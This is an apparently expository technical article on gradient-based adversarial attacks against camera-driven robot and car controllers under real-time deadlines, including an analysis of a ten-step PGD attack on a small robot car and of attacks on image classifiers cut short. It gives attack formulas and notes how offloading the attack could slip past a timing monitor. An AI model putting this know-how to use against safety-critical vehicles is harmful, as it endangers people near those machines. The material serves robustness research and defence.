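# Adversarial attacks on robot and vehicle controllers under real-time limits

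## Gradient-based attacks and the time a control loop leaves them

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to its input that causes a wrong output. Much of the research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, and the attacker can spend as long as necessary on each picture. Neural networks now also steer cars, guide surgical instruments and move robot arms. These networks may receive a new camera image every few hundredths of a second and act on it at once, so a change tailored to one image is of little use if it is ready only after the next one arrives.

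The strongest common attacks build up their change to the input in many small steps, each of which takes time. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) observed in *ROOM* that the designers of these attacks had treated running time as secondary because they assumed no deadline. An attack on a moving machine does have a deadline, and the number of steps that fit before it depends on how long each step takes and how much time the machine's controller leaves free between decisions.

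### A learned controller in closed loop

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe one turn of the control loop in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The controller receives an observation of the world's current state and chooses an action, which moves the world into its next state. For a car that steers by camera, the state is the position and speed of the car and of everything around it, the observation is one camera image, and the action is a steering angle. The function from observation to action is called the policy, and running the trained network to get an action is called inference. Some policies come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), others from imitation of human drivers. The attacks below work on either kind because they need only the trained network.

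The control period is the time between two successive decisions. A controller that decides 20 times a second has a control period of 50 ms.

A controller works in a closed loop, where each action changes the next observation, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. If a car steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road slightly further to the right, and a good controller corrects for it. One perturbed image may therefore do nothing, although errors can also build up until the car reaches a position its training never covered. An attacker who wants a lasting effect will usually need to perturb many images in a row. At 20 images a second, an attack that takes 40 steps per image requires 800 steps a second.

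### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation x, so the controller receives x + δ. With no limit on δ, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole image. Researchers therefore set a perturbation bound ε. For images, ε is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, written |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i and known as a max-norm or L∞ bound. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that this bound allows any number of pixels to change by up to the limit. Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 on the first scale equals about 0.031 on the second.

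Even very small bounds leave room for damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n input values by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked Atari-playing networks that take in four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. In a linear model with that many inputs, an ε of 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure) would shift the sum by about 2.8. Deep networks are not linear,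 but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen. They changed a large classifier's label with an ε of 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without the weights can often train a substitute network, attack it, and use the result against the original. The setting also suits developers testing a controller, since they already have the weights. Computing each gradient takes the time of a run through the attacked network, or through a copy of the same size.

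### One step or many

A loss function L measures how far the network's output is from some reference output. Its gradient with respect to the input gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

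x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean observation, x′ the perturbed one, θ the network's weights, y the reference output, and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), so practically every input value moves by the full ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states that the method requires one call to back-propagation, the backward pass that computes the gradient. A forward pass has to come first. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the result is the worst perturbation the bound allows, but for a deep network it is an approximation. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed for speed rather than for the best possible result.

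In a classifier, y is the correct label, but a camera image sent to a controller has no label, so the attacker needs another reference. Tekgul and Marchal use the action that the policy prefers on the clean observation and lower the policy's preference for it. For robots with continuous actions, such as joint forces, they lower the output of a second network that estimates future reward, and they warn that a lower estimate does not necessarily lead the policy to a worse action. Schott and colleagues give another form, in which the attacker maximises the distance between the policy's output on x′ and its output on x. This distance has its minimum, zero, at the clean observation, so for the usual smooth distances the gradient there is also zero, and the attack has to start from a slightly shifted point.

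Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

The index k counts the steps, and x⁰ is either the clean observation or a random point within the bound. The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which under a max-norm bound is simple clipping: a value that has moved further than ε from its clean original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and so does one that has left the valid range for pixels. Kurakin and colleagues published this as the "basic iterative method". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random starting points and made it the standard test of robustness. (Their printed formula has the gradient at x where it should have xᵏ. Taken literally it would push in the same direction at every step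 and end up where FGSM does.)

The extra steps strengthen the attack because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier of small photographs at a perturbation bound of 8 out of 255. FGSM reduced its accuracy from 92.7% on clean images to 27.5%, seven PGD steps reduced it to 1.2%, and twenty reduced it to 0.8%. When they trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, it reached 90.9% against FGSM but 0.0% against seven PGD steps, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it seem robust.

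The number of steps considered sufficient has varied since then. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), evaluations often run to 1,000 or more forward and backward passes, but in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) the loss levelled off before the end of a 20-step run. Both figures come from attacks on classifiers with no real-time limit.

Another widely used attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong output. It minimises the length of δ plus a constant c times a penalty for not reaching that output, often with a search over several values of c. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner recommend 1,000 iterations.

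### Why the steps have to queue

Each step of PGD needs the gradient at the point the previous step produced, so the second step cannot start until the first has computed x¹. Forty steps therefore require forty consecutive forward and backward passes, which cannot run in parallel even on forty processors.

Graphics processors get much of their speed from batching, which means passing many inputs through the network together. An evaluator with 10,000 stored test images can advance a whole batch one step at a time, which steeply reduces the average time per image. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, and an attacker can batch those restarts too. Neither use of batching shortens the chain of steps for a single image. In a control loop, the attacker has only one image to work on, because the next one depends on an action the controller has not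 yet taken. Batching can let the attacker run several attempts in parallel within the control period, but it doesn't fit more steps into each attempt.

### The time budget

Suppose that an observation arrives at the start of a control period of length T. The controller needs some time r for its response: it feeds the observation through the network and carries out the action. If the action is to come within the same period, the perturbed observation has to reach the controller no later than T − r. Tekgul and Marchal write this limit as

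T_max = 1/(frame rate) − (response time)

and treat any attack that needs more time than T_max after the observation arrives as one that would have to stop or delay the environment, which they call infeasible in practice.

The formula uses the interval between camera frames, which is not always the control period. The Atari agents see 60 frames a second but choose a new action only every fourth frame, so frames are about 17 ms apart and decisions about 67 ms apart. The frame interval is the right limit for an attacker who perturbs every frame as it arrives, and it makes the test stricter.

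Let g be the time of one gradient step, meaning one forward pass, one backward pass and the update. The number of steps that fit is

K = (T − r) / g, rounded down.

The following figures are invented, with round numbers, for two controllers that both decide 20 times a second.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Control period T | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Response time r | 2 ms | 30 ms |
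| Time left, T − r | 48 ms | 20 ms |
| One gradient step g | 4 ms | 60 ms |
| Steps that fit, K | 12 | 0 |

Twelve steps make a respectable attack, but Mądry and colleagues used 40 on handwritten digits. To allow 40 steps, the small network would have to slow down to about 6 decisions a second. Even single-step FGSM does not fit against the large network. One step would need a period of 90 ms, and ten steps would need 630 ms.

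A larger network leaves the attacker less of the control period and makes each gradient step take longer. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass that computes only the input gradient needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a gradient step takes about twice as long as inference on the same hardware. One step then fits only if inference takes up no more than a third of the control period, and ten steps fit only if it takes up less than a twentieth. Small controllers on good hardware have that much slack. On Tekgul and Marchal's Pong player, for example, an FGSM perturbation took 1.3 ms of the available 16.3 ms. Developers of large policies tend to leave less of the period unused.

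K is an upper limit because it leaves out the time for copying images and adding the perturbation, and treats g as a constant. Computing times vary between runs, so an attack whose average time just fits will miss many of its deadlines. Even an attack that fits delays the controller's observation within the period.

### An attack cut short may not reach its bound

Truncation means stopping an iterative attack after as many steps as the deadline allows. It has a simple side effect that is easy to miss in published comparisons. A sign step of size α moves each input value by at most α. After K steps from the clean observation, no value can have moved by more than K·α. The attacker can use the whole bound only if

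K · α ≥ ε.

Published settings meet this reach condition with some margin. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, a reach of 0.4, for a bound of 0.3. For photographs they used 7 steps of 2, a reach of 14, for a bound of 8. Kurakin and colleagues fixed α at 1 and chose enough steps for the perturbation to get to the edge of the allowed region while limiting computation. Their rule gives 10 steps for ε = 8.

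Only 12 of the first attack's 40 steps fit in the small network's control period. If the step size is unchanged, those 12 steps can produce a perturbation of at most 0.12, which is 40% of the bound that the experimenter will report. If the attack fails, the reader cannot tell whether 12 steps were too few to find a harmful perturbation or whether the perturbation was too small. A fair comparison increases the step size when fewer steps fit, to at least α = ε/K for K steps. FGSM is the case K = 1 and can always reach the full bound, which is one reason a single large step can beat several small ones under a tight deadline.

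With a random start, a value may begin at the lower edge of its range and have to travel 2ε to reach the upper edge, so reaching every corner from every starting point requires K · α ≥ 2ε. Neither of Mądry and colleagues' two settings meets this stricter condition, but this did no visible harm, since only a few values start near the wrong edge.

An attack needs enough total reach to get to the edge of the bound, but that alone is not sufficient. With α at its minimum, a value gets to the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, which leaves no steps for corrections. Attacks in image classification usually allow more reach. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, for a total reach of five times the bound.

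Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticised PGD on related grounds. Its step size is fixed regardless of how many steps are available. They found that the loss stops rising after a few iterations for all but very small step sizes, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the entire allowed range at once, and halves it at set checkpoints if progress has stalled. Each iteration still requires one forward and one backward pass. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of 43 robustly trained classifiers, but the average gain was small. It left 54.00% accuracy on average, against 54.84% for the most successful single variant.

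Later evidence on Auto-PGD is mixed. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that it often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse, while *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still relies on it. Even under a deadline, Auto-PGD's steps are large enough to cross the allowed perturbation range. But it sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, which the attacker has to know beforehand, and the smallest budget Croce and Hein compared was 25 iterations, twice as many as fit in the small network's period.

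Carlini and Wagner's attack is no easier to shorten. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) cuts it to 100 iterations, which required a new search for the learning rate and the constant c because the original values suited longer runs.

### Latency, throughput and whose processor it is

Papers on fast attacks often report throughput, in images per second. For a control loop, the relevant measure is latency, the time from the arrival of an image to the finished perturbation for that image. The two can differ greatly. For a controller that decides 20 times a second, a program that processes 100 images together in half a second has ample throughput, at 200 images per second, but its latency of 500 ms spans ten control periods.

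Guesmi and colleagues report their main results in frames per second, with 1,250 for handwritten digits, 200 for small photographs and 16 for large ones. If the images are processed one at a time, these rates correspond to 0.8 ms, 5 ms and 62.5 ms per image. The last is too slow for a 50 ms control period, even before counting the controller's own computation time. Their algorithm includes a deadline. It compares the elapsed time with the time allowed before each step and stops when none is left. Because it checks only before each step, the last step can still run over by up to its full length. This overrun is negligible for a small network, but if a gradient step takes longer than the control period, the overrun alone can be enough to miss the deadline.

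The budget also depends on where the attack runs. If it runs on the controller's own processor, gradient steps compete with inference, and each slows the other when they overlap. The response time r that the developer measured without an attack is then too low, so K is too high. Memory can also run short, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which inference alone can discard.

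An attacker with separate hardware does not change the controller's response time r, but can reduce the gradient step time g by using a faster machine. If that machine ran the large network's gradient step in 10 ms instead of 60, two steps would fit into the remaining 20 ms, provided that moving images back and forth took negligible time. The attacker must still leave time for the controller to respond, since the controller cannot start processing an image it has not received. The attacker can avoid this limit by letting every observation arrive one period late, but then the controller is acting on old images, and any loss of performance is partly due to the delay. A timing claim is hard to use unless it specifies the hardware on both sides, because an attack that completes twelve steps on a workstation may complete only one in the same time on a robot's onboard computer.

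### Simulators that wait

Most experiments on learned controllers take place in simulation, and many simulators pause between requests. The program gets an observation, computes an action and submits it, and the simulator then advances the world by one period. Gym, the toolkit that Tekgul and Marchal used for their agents, works this way.

A simulator that waits for the attack to finish is convenient for research, but its results can't support any conclusion about real time. Running 40 PGD steps against the large network in the example takes 2.4 seconds per image, at 60 ms per step. If the simulator waits, one minute of driving, or 1,200 images, takes 48 minutes to compute, and the recorded trajectory shows a car under attack at every step. On a road, a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres and makes 48 decisions in those 2.4 seconds. Readers could not tell from the published crash rate whether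 the simulator had waited.

Experiments that stop the simulated clock during the attack are still useful for showing the damage an attacker without time limits could do. Withstanding such an attacker is also a harder test for a controller than withstanding one with limited time. But these experiments do not show that the attack would work against a running machine. To support that claim, experimenters have to let the simulated clock run during the attack, or at least report how long the attack takes per observation alongside the control period.

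Tekgul and Marchal go further and conclude that iterative attacks cannot work in real life at all, because the attacker has to query the agent with many altered versions of the same state and reset the environment in between. This is true when the attacker tests the altered states on the agent itself. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the gradient steps on the copy without resetting anything, and is limited instead by K, which may be 0 or 12.

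### Work done before the observation arrives

If too few steps fit into the period, an attacker can move some of the work to an earlier time. Online cost is the computing time spent after the observation arrives, and only this counts against T_max. Offline cost is the time spent beforehand. Guesmi and colleagues treat the two as separate budgets, with the familiar attacks at the extremes: ordinary PGD has no offline time and unlimited online time, and a perturbation that is complete before the observation arrives has unlimited offline time and no online time. (Strictly, even the latter has some online cost, because something has to add it to the image. Tekgul and Marchal measured about 0.03 ms.)

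A universal perturbation belongs to the second extreme. It is one fixed pattern that the attacker computes from earlier observations and adds to every new one. Because it does not adapt to what the camera currently shows, Guesmi and colleagues expect it to succeed less often than a perturbation made for each image.

In a warm start, the attacker begins the gradient steps from a perturbation prepared earlier instead of from zero or random noise, hoping that a few steps will then be as effective as many. This also helps when a few steps from zero would not reach the edge of the perturbation bound, since a prepared perturbation can already lie there.

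A perturbation generator is a second network that the attacker trains in advance to output a perturbation for any observation it receives. During the attack, computing each perturbation requires one forward pass through the generator and no gradient of the controller. The attack's speed therefore depends on the size of the generator, which the attacker chooses, rather than the size of the controller.

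| Method | Online cost per observation | Adapts to the observation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | K gradient steps | Yes |
| FGSM | One gradient step | Yes |
| Warm start | A few gradient steps | Yes, from a prepared pattern |
| Perturbation generator | One forward pass of the generator | Yes, as far as its training carries over |
| Universal perturbation | One addition | No |

To prepare an attack offline, the attacker needs the weights early enough, along with observations that resemble those the controller will later receive. Tekgul and Marchal recorded one full episode of each agent's play to get such observations. They acknowledge that one episode of an Atari game is much like the next. Camera footage from a public road does not repeat in this way.

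## A ten-step attack that stalled a small self-driving car

An attacker can also ignore the time budget and make the controller wait for every gradient step to finish. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on the same small computer that steered their robot car. PGD disturbed the steering more than FGSM, but it also cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. PGD was therefore partly a denial-of-service attack, one that makes a system too slow to use or stops it.

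### The car and the trials

The measurements come from a Yahboom X3, a small wheeled robot that carries a compact computer with its own graphics processor, the Nvidia Jetson Orin NX. Its camera takes 30 images a second. The software keeps the lower half of each image, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, rescales the colour values and passes the result to ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Nguyen and colleagues retrained this network to output the two coordinates of a point on the road for the car to aim at. The horizontal coordinate sets the steering and the vertical one influences the speed, which was 1 to 2 metres per second.

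The car had to finish inference within 33 ms to keep up with its camera, and it had to move its motors within 100 ms of taking an image.

Every trial had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack, and each attack had ten trials. The main measure was steering deviation, the absolute difference between the steering value on an attacked frame and the mean value from a run without an attack. For scale, the steering commands in a short log excerpt in the paper all have a magnitude of about 0.29.

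| Condition | Steering deviation | Processing time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD, ten steps on every third frame | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Added delay | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Random noise on the camera image | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |

The paper's text describes the frame rate under FGSM as roughly unchanged, but its results table shows a 21.1% drop. The estimate of processing time under added delay is also close to meaningless, since its confidence interval runs from −1,104% to +3,738%. The frame rates varied much less between trials.

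### How long the car waited

Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the forward and backward pass of FGSM takes about 2.3 times as much computation as a normal inference, and that ten steps of PGD take about 23 times as much. To reduce this, they attacked only every third frame, which brings the estimated average to roughly eight times the normal computation per frame.

The log excerpt covers three frames with PGD switched off, which took 17 to 22 ms to process, or 19 ms on average. That leaves about 14 ms of the 33 ms limit. If inference accounts for most of the 19 ms, a gradient step that takes 2.3 times as long as inference would take around 40 ms, so not even one would fit in the remaining time. FGSM's measured increase in processing time was much smaller, at 23.8%. That is about 4.5 ms on a 19 ms frame, so three steps would fit. Ten steps would exceed the limit on either figure.

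The measured delay from PGD is harder to interpret. Processing time rose by 3,360%, to about 35 times normal, or some 660 ms per frame. This figure probably describes only the attacked frames. If every frame had taken 660 ms in a loop that handles one frame at a time, the frame rate would have dropped to 1.5 frames a second, a fall of more than 90% rather than 68.5%. Even for attacked frames alone, the increase is 14 times what ten FGSM steps should add. Nguyen and colleagues mention that frames queue behind the slow one, which may account for some of the excess.

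The frame rate gives a second estimate of how long the attacked frame takes. At 30 frames a second, three frames normally take 100 ms. With the rate down by 68.5%, they take about 317 ms, so if the two clean frames still take 33 ms each, the attacked one takes about 250 ms. The timestamps in the log excerpt are further apart, at about 17 frames a second, and starting from that rate, the attacked frame takes about 440 ms. All these estimates are well over the 100 ms limit. At 1 to 2 metres per second, the car would travel between 25 cm and almost 90 cm in 250 to 440 ms.

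A faster computer helped only a little. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a second car, a JetRacer with the weaker Jetson Nano, and report that PGD's computing overhead was 27% lower on the Yahboom's graphics processor. Memory was sufficient, since peak use was 178 MB under PGD and 95 MB without an attack, and a board of this kind has several gigabytes.

The stall also weakens the attack. While the ten steps are running, the car has no new command and presumably continues with the last one, which came from a clean frame. The command from the attacked frame arrives at the end of the wait, and the command from the next clean frame replaces it after one normal interval. If the two frames between attacks really are clean, the perturbed command is in force for about a tenth of the time, compared with a third without the stall. A deviation averaged over frames does not reflect this, because it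 gives a command that lasted 33 ms the same weight as one that lasted 250 ms.

### Perturbation or delay

The steering deviation of 0.42 under PGD could come from the perturbed images, the delay, or both. The trials with added delay cut the frame rate by 75.4%, slightly more than PGD did, but the steering deviated by only 0.067. Dropping frames gave a similar result. Delay by itself therefore seems to explain little of the 0.42.

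This comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that delays can be spaced differently even when the average frame rate is similar. If the added delay was the same on every frame, the car got a new command about every 135 ms, whereas under PGD it got two at the normal pace and then none for 250 ms or more. A better control would run the ten gradient steps on every third frame and then give the network the clean image, so that only the delay remained. Nguyen and colleagues list "sham" trials, which follow the steps of an attack without any malicious change, but they report no results for them.

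The second weakness is that the deviation can be small even when a late steering command takes effect in the wrong place. A car that is still holding the command for a straight road as it enters a bend may leave the track with a steering value close to its average. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the car's actual path, lane departures or collisions, so the small deviation under delay does not show that the delay was harmless.

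An earlier experiment suggests that it was not. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) added waiting time to a steering network on a tenth-scale car and tested whether the car could still complete laps safely. The network had learned from a human driver who took 8.33 seconds for a 17-metre lap, about 2 metres per second. The car could drive at that speed with the network's normal computing time of 24 ms and with 49 ms, but not with 74 ms or more. It could make up for longer delays by slowing down, and its fastest safe lap went from 8.5 seconds at 24 ms to 12.5 seconds at 124 ms.

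Tampuu and colleagues explain this by multiplying delay by speed, which gives the distance the car covers between seeing the road and acting on what it saw. With a delay of 124 ms, their car covered about 17 cm at its fastest safe speed. The wait for PGD corresponds to at least 25 cm. The comparison is rough because the cars and tracks differ, but it makes it plausible that the stall alone would have spoiled the driving. In both experiments, a longer computing time also meant fewer decisions per second, so neither experiment shows whether the delay or the lower decision rate did more damage.

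Delay may therefore explain little of the recorded deviation but much of the harm to the driving. Tampuu and colleagues also found a partial remedy for steady delays. They trained networks to predict the human driver's command from slightly after each image, and a network trained to predict 150 ms ahead could drive at the original speed with a delay of 99 or 124 ms. The same network could not complete a lap at any speed with delays of 24 to 74 ms, so the method would hardly help a car whose delay jumps on every third frame.

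### Small steps inside a large bound

Nguyen and colleagues set the perturbation bound to ε = 1 and the PGD step size to α = 0.01, so ten steps can change each value by at most 0.1. That is a tenth of the bound, far short of the reach condition. The attack began from a random point within the bound. If each value was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as is usual, the starting noise had an average size of 0.5. In that case, the perturbation that reached the network was mostly random noise, with a small correction from the gradient.

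These values are in rescaled colour units, each equal to about 57 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The bound is therefore roughly seven times the 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used for photographs. The starting noise changes a colour value by about 29 levels on average and would be plainly visible. The ten steps add at most about 6 levels.

Six levels can still affect the output a great deal, because the effects of the gradient steps add up across the pixels while those of the noise mostly cancel out. For a linear model with 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and weights of equal size, the ten steps would shift the output about 67 times as much as the starting noise typically does. However, a deep network is far from linear under such heavy noise, which can disrupt it in ways this calculation leaves out.

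Applying random noise of the same size without gradient steps would help show how much of the PGD result came from noise. The paper's closest test added random noise to the camera image and produced a deviation of 0.196, nearly half of the 0.419 under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the strength of that noise, so it may have been weaker or stronger than PGD's random start. The test shows that unstructured noise could move this car's steering considerably, but it does not isolate the contribution of noise to the PGD result.

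The bound is also somewhat uncertain. The text gives ε = 1, but the log excerpt, labelled as a PGD run, lists ε = 0.3 with the same step size and number of steps. With a bound of 0.3, the starting noise would be smaller, averaging 0.15, and the steps could cover a third of the bound. The reach condition fails with either bound.

The results also cannot show that ten steps are better than one. FGSM used the full bound, so its perturbation was larger than PGD's, but it disturbed the steering less. One possible reason is that a single step of 57 levels goes far beyond the region where the gradient is reliable. But the two attacks also differed in random noise, in delay and probably in how many frames they changed. With the same computing time, PGD could have reached the bound from a clean start with a step size of 0.1, or from any random start with 0.2. Either step size might well have done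 more damage, so 0.42 is a poor measure of how much the network can withstand.

### What a timing monitor would notice

It is easy to notice when a controller that normally needs 19 ms per frame suddenly needs several hundred. Nguyen and colleagues propose using such timing changes to detect attacks. A jump in processing time together with a falling frame rate and erratic steering would point to PGD, while a falling frame rate with nearly normal steering would point to a plain denial of service. They also suggest a deadline after which the software abandons slow processing, and a separate watchdog routine that restarts a stalled component. They did not build or test any of these defences.

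The idea is older than attacks on learned controllers. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) monitored a conventional controller that ran 50 times a second to balance a pendulum. Once the controller had warmed up, its running time stayed within a range about 0.6 microseconds wide. A separate trusted chip checked the running time and, if it fell outside this range, handed control to a simpler, safe controller on the same chip. The chip also monitored the idle program, which runs when the controller has nothing to do, because an attacker could otherwise run extra code during that time. Using a separate chip matters in a case like the Yahboom, where the attacker is assumed to control the car's software already and could switch off a monitor on the same computer.

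Neural networks on small shared computers vary more than this in how long they take to run. Mohan and colleagues had to reserve a processor core and disable interrupts to get such a narrow band, while the three log entries from the Yahboom differ by more than 5 ms. Slowdowns can be far larger even without an attack. In *DeepPicar* (2017), a study of a small car with a neural steering network, competition for shared resources made the control loop take up to 11.6 times as long. In *TrackShield* (2026), Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues chose not to use timing to trigger their defence. They argue that a time threshold needs new tuning for every device and is also crossed when the processor slows down from heat or when other programs compete for it.

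A threshold loose enough to tolerate such slowdowns could still detect a 35-fold increase, especially one that recurs every third frame. It would miss FGSM, which adds 23.8% and brings a frame from 19 ms to about 23.5 ms, barely above the slowest of the three clean frames in the log.

ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, already has a simple version of this check. According to ROS's *Quality of Service settings*, a developer can set a deadline, the longest time expected between two messages in a stream. With a 100 ms deadline on steering commands, every attacked frame on the Yahboom would have counted as a violation. People watching the video could also notice the slowdown.

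*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) aims for a short running time so that a system failure does not reveal the attack. It cites the same 100 ms limit, although it counts anything up to 200 ms as near real time.

### The same attack from another computer

The Yahboom stalled because the attack ran on the car's processor and the control loop waited for it to finish. A perturbed image takes no longer to process than a clean one, since ResNet-18 performs the same calculations whatever the image contains. If the attacker ran the ten steps on a separate machine and the perturbed image arrived on time, the car's processing time and frame rate would stay normal. A monitor like the one Mohan and colleagues built, which checks only the controller's processor, would not detect the attack.

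With about 14 ms to spare per frame, the attacker's ten steps would have to take less than 1.4 ms each, image transfers included. If they took longer, the images would arrive late and the intervals between frames would lengthen, even though the car's processor was working normally.

Some attacks are designed to cause delay. SlowTrack, which Gu and colleagues defend against, targets systems that follow many objects from one camera image to the next. Its perturbations make the system detect objects that do not exist. The tracker keeps these phantoms in memory and compares them with every new detection, so its workload grows from frame to frame. The victim's own software does this extra work, so the delay remains even if the attacker computes the perturbation on another machine. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the tracking stage took about 140 ms under attack, and about 6 ms once Gu and colleagues had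 limited how many objects it could compare. The Yahboom's road follower keeps no such list of objects, so an attack cannot slow it this way.

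## What is lost when an attack on an image classifier is cut short

The robot car had to wait for all ten gradient steps to finish. An attacker can avoid such a stall by stopping at the deadline and using whatever perturbation is ready. In 2022, Guesmi and colleagues measured how much this weakens attacks on image classifiers, where the effect is easy to count because each image is a separate trial and its label either changes or stays the same.

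### A loop that checks the clock

The attack program checks the clock before every gradient step and returns the current perturbation when time runs out. The attacker therefore always has a perturbation to add to the image, though it may be too weak to change the label.

In this targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, and each step lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Guesmi and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even if it isn't the one the attacker picked. An attack that is free to end at any wrong label might need fewer steps.

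They tested one classifier on each of three standard image collections. For MNIST, which contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, they used a small seven-layer network. For CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, they used Wide ResNet-34. For ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, here 224 by 224 pixels, they used VGG-19.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The third column, which follows from the reach condition, gives the furthest the steps could move a pixel from its clean value, as a share of the bound.

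| Images and bound | Steps | Largest change from a zero start | Accuracy, zero start | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 100% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| | 10 | 100% | 84.9% | 47% | 13.7% |
| | 5 | 52% | 96.8% | 89.5% | 47.7% |
| | 3 | 31% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 69.4% |
| | 2 | 21% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
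| | 4 | 100% | 9.56% | 8.8% | 6.74% |
| | 3 | 78% | 19% | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| | 2 | 52% | 40.87% | 32.28% | 26.53% |
| | 1 | 26% | 71.66% | 62.1% | 48.81% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5 | 100% | 15.62% | 12.5% | 8.37% |
| | 3 | 78% | 34.37% | 28.12% | 20.87% |
| | 1 | 26% | 75% | 71.87% | 55.62% |

On MNIST, an attack starting from zero perturbation fools the classifier on almost every image after 40 steps, but fails on 85% of them after ten. Shortening the attack does much less harm to its success rate on photographs, where three steps still fool the classifier on about four in five CIFAR-10 images and two in three ImageNet images.

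The ImageNet figures probably come from very few images. Every ImageNet accuracy for a zero or random start is a multiple of 1/32 (15.62%, for example, is 5/32), as it would be for a sample of 32. With 32 images, the gap between the two starts after three steps would be two images.

### How much of the loss comes from small steps

Guesmi and colleagues kept the step size the same when they reduced the number of steps. It was 8/255 (about 0.031) on MNIST and 2/255 (about 0.0078) on both collections of photographs. The shorter attacks therefore had a smaller perturbation and fewer chances to improve it. On MNIST, accuracy was 96.8% after five steps, which could use about half of the stated bound, and 99.5% after two steps, which could use about a fifth.

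On CIFAR-10, cutting the attack from 20 steps to four weakens it by fewer than 10 percentage points. Four steps are just enough to reach the bound, so this loss comes from taking fewer steps. Cutting the attack from four steps to one weakens it by another 62 points and also shrinks the largest possible change to the image to a quarter of the bound.

Mądry and colleagues' FGSM result allows a rough estimate of how much of this second loss was avoidable. Their single step used the full bound of 8/255, almost the same as the 0.03 here, and left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 27.5% accuracy. If one full-size step had worked as well against this classifier, it would have left about 28% accuracy instead of 72%. About 44 of the 72 points would then be due to the unchanged step size and 28 to the missing steps. This probably overstates what a single step would have achieved here, because Mądry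 and colleagues attacked a different network and did not have to make it output a particular label.

The MNIST results are less clear-cut. Ten steps can move a pixel by 0.314, just above the bound of 0.3, so a single step in the wrong direction leaves it at about 0.25. But a random start does much better with the same ten steps (47% against 84.9%), even though half of its pixels start on the wrong side and have further to go, so the starting point itself evidently matters. The random noise may cause misclassifications by itself, or it may move the image to a point where the gradient gives a better direction.

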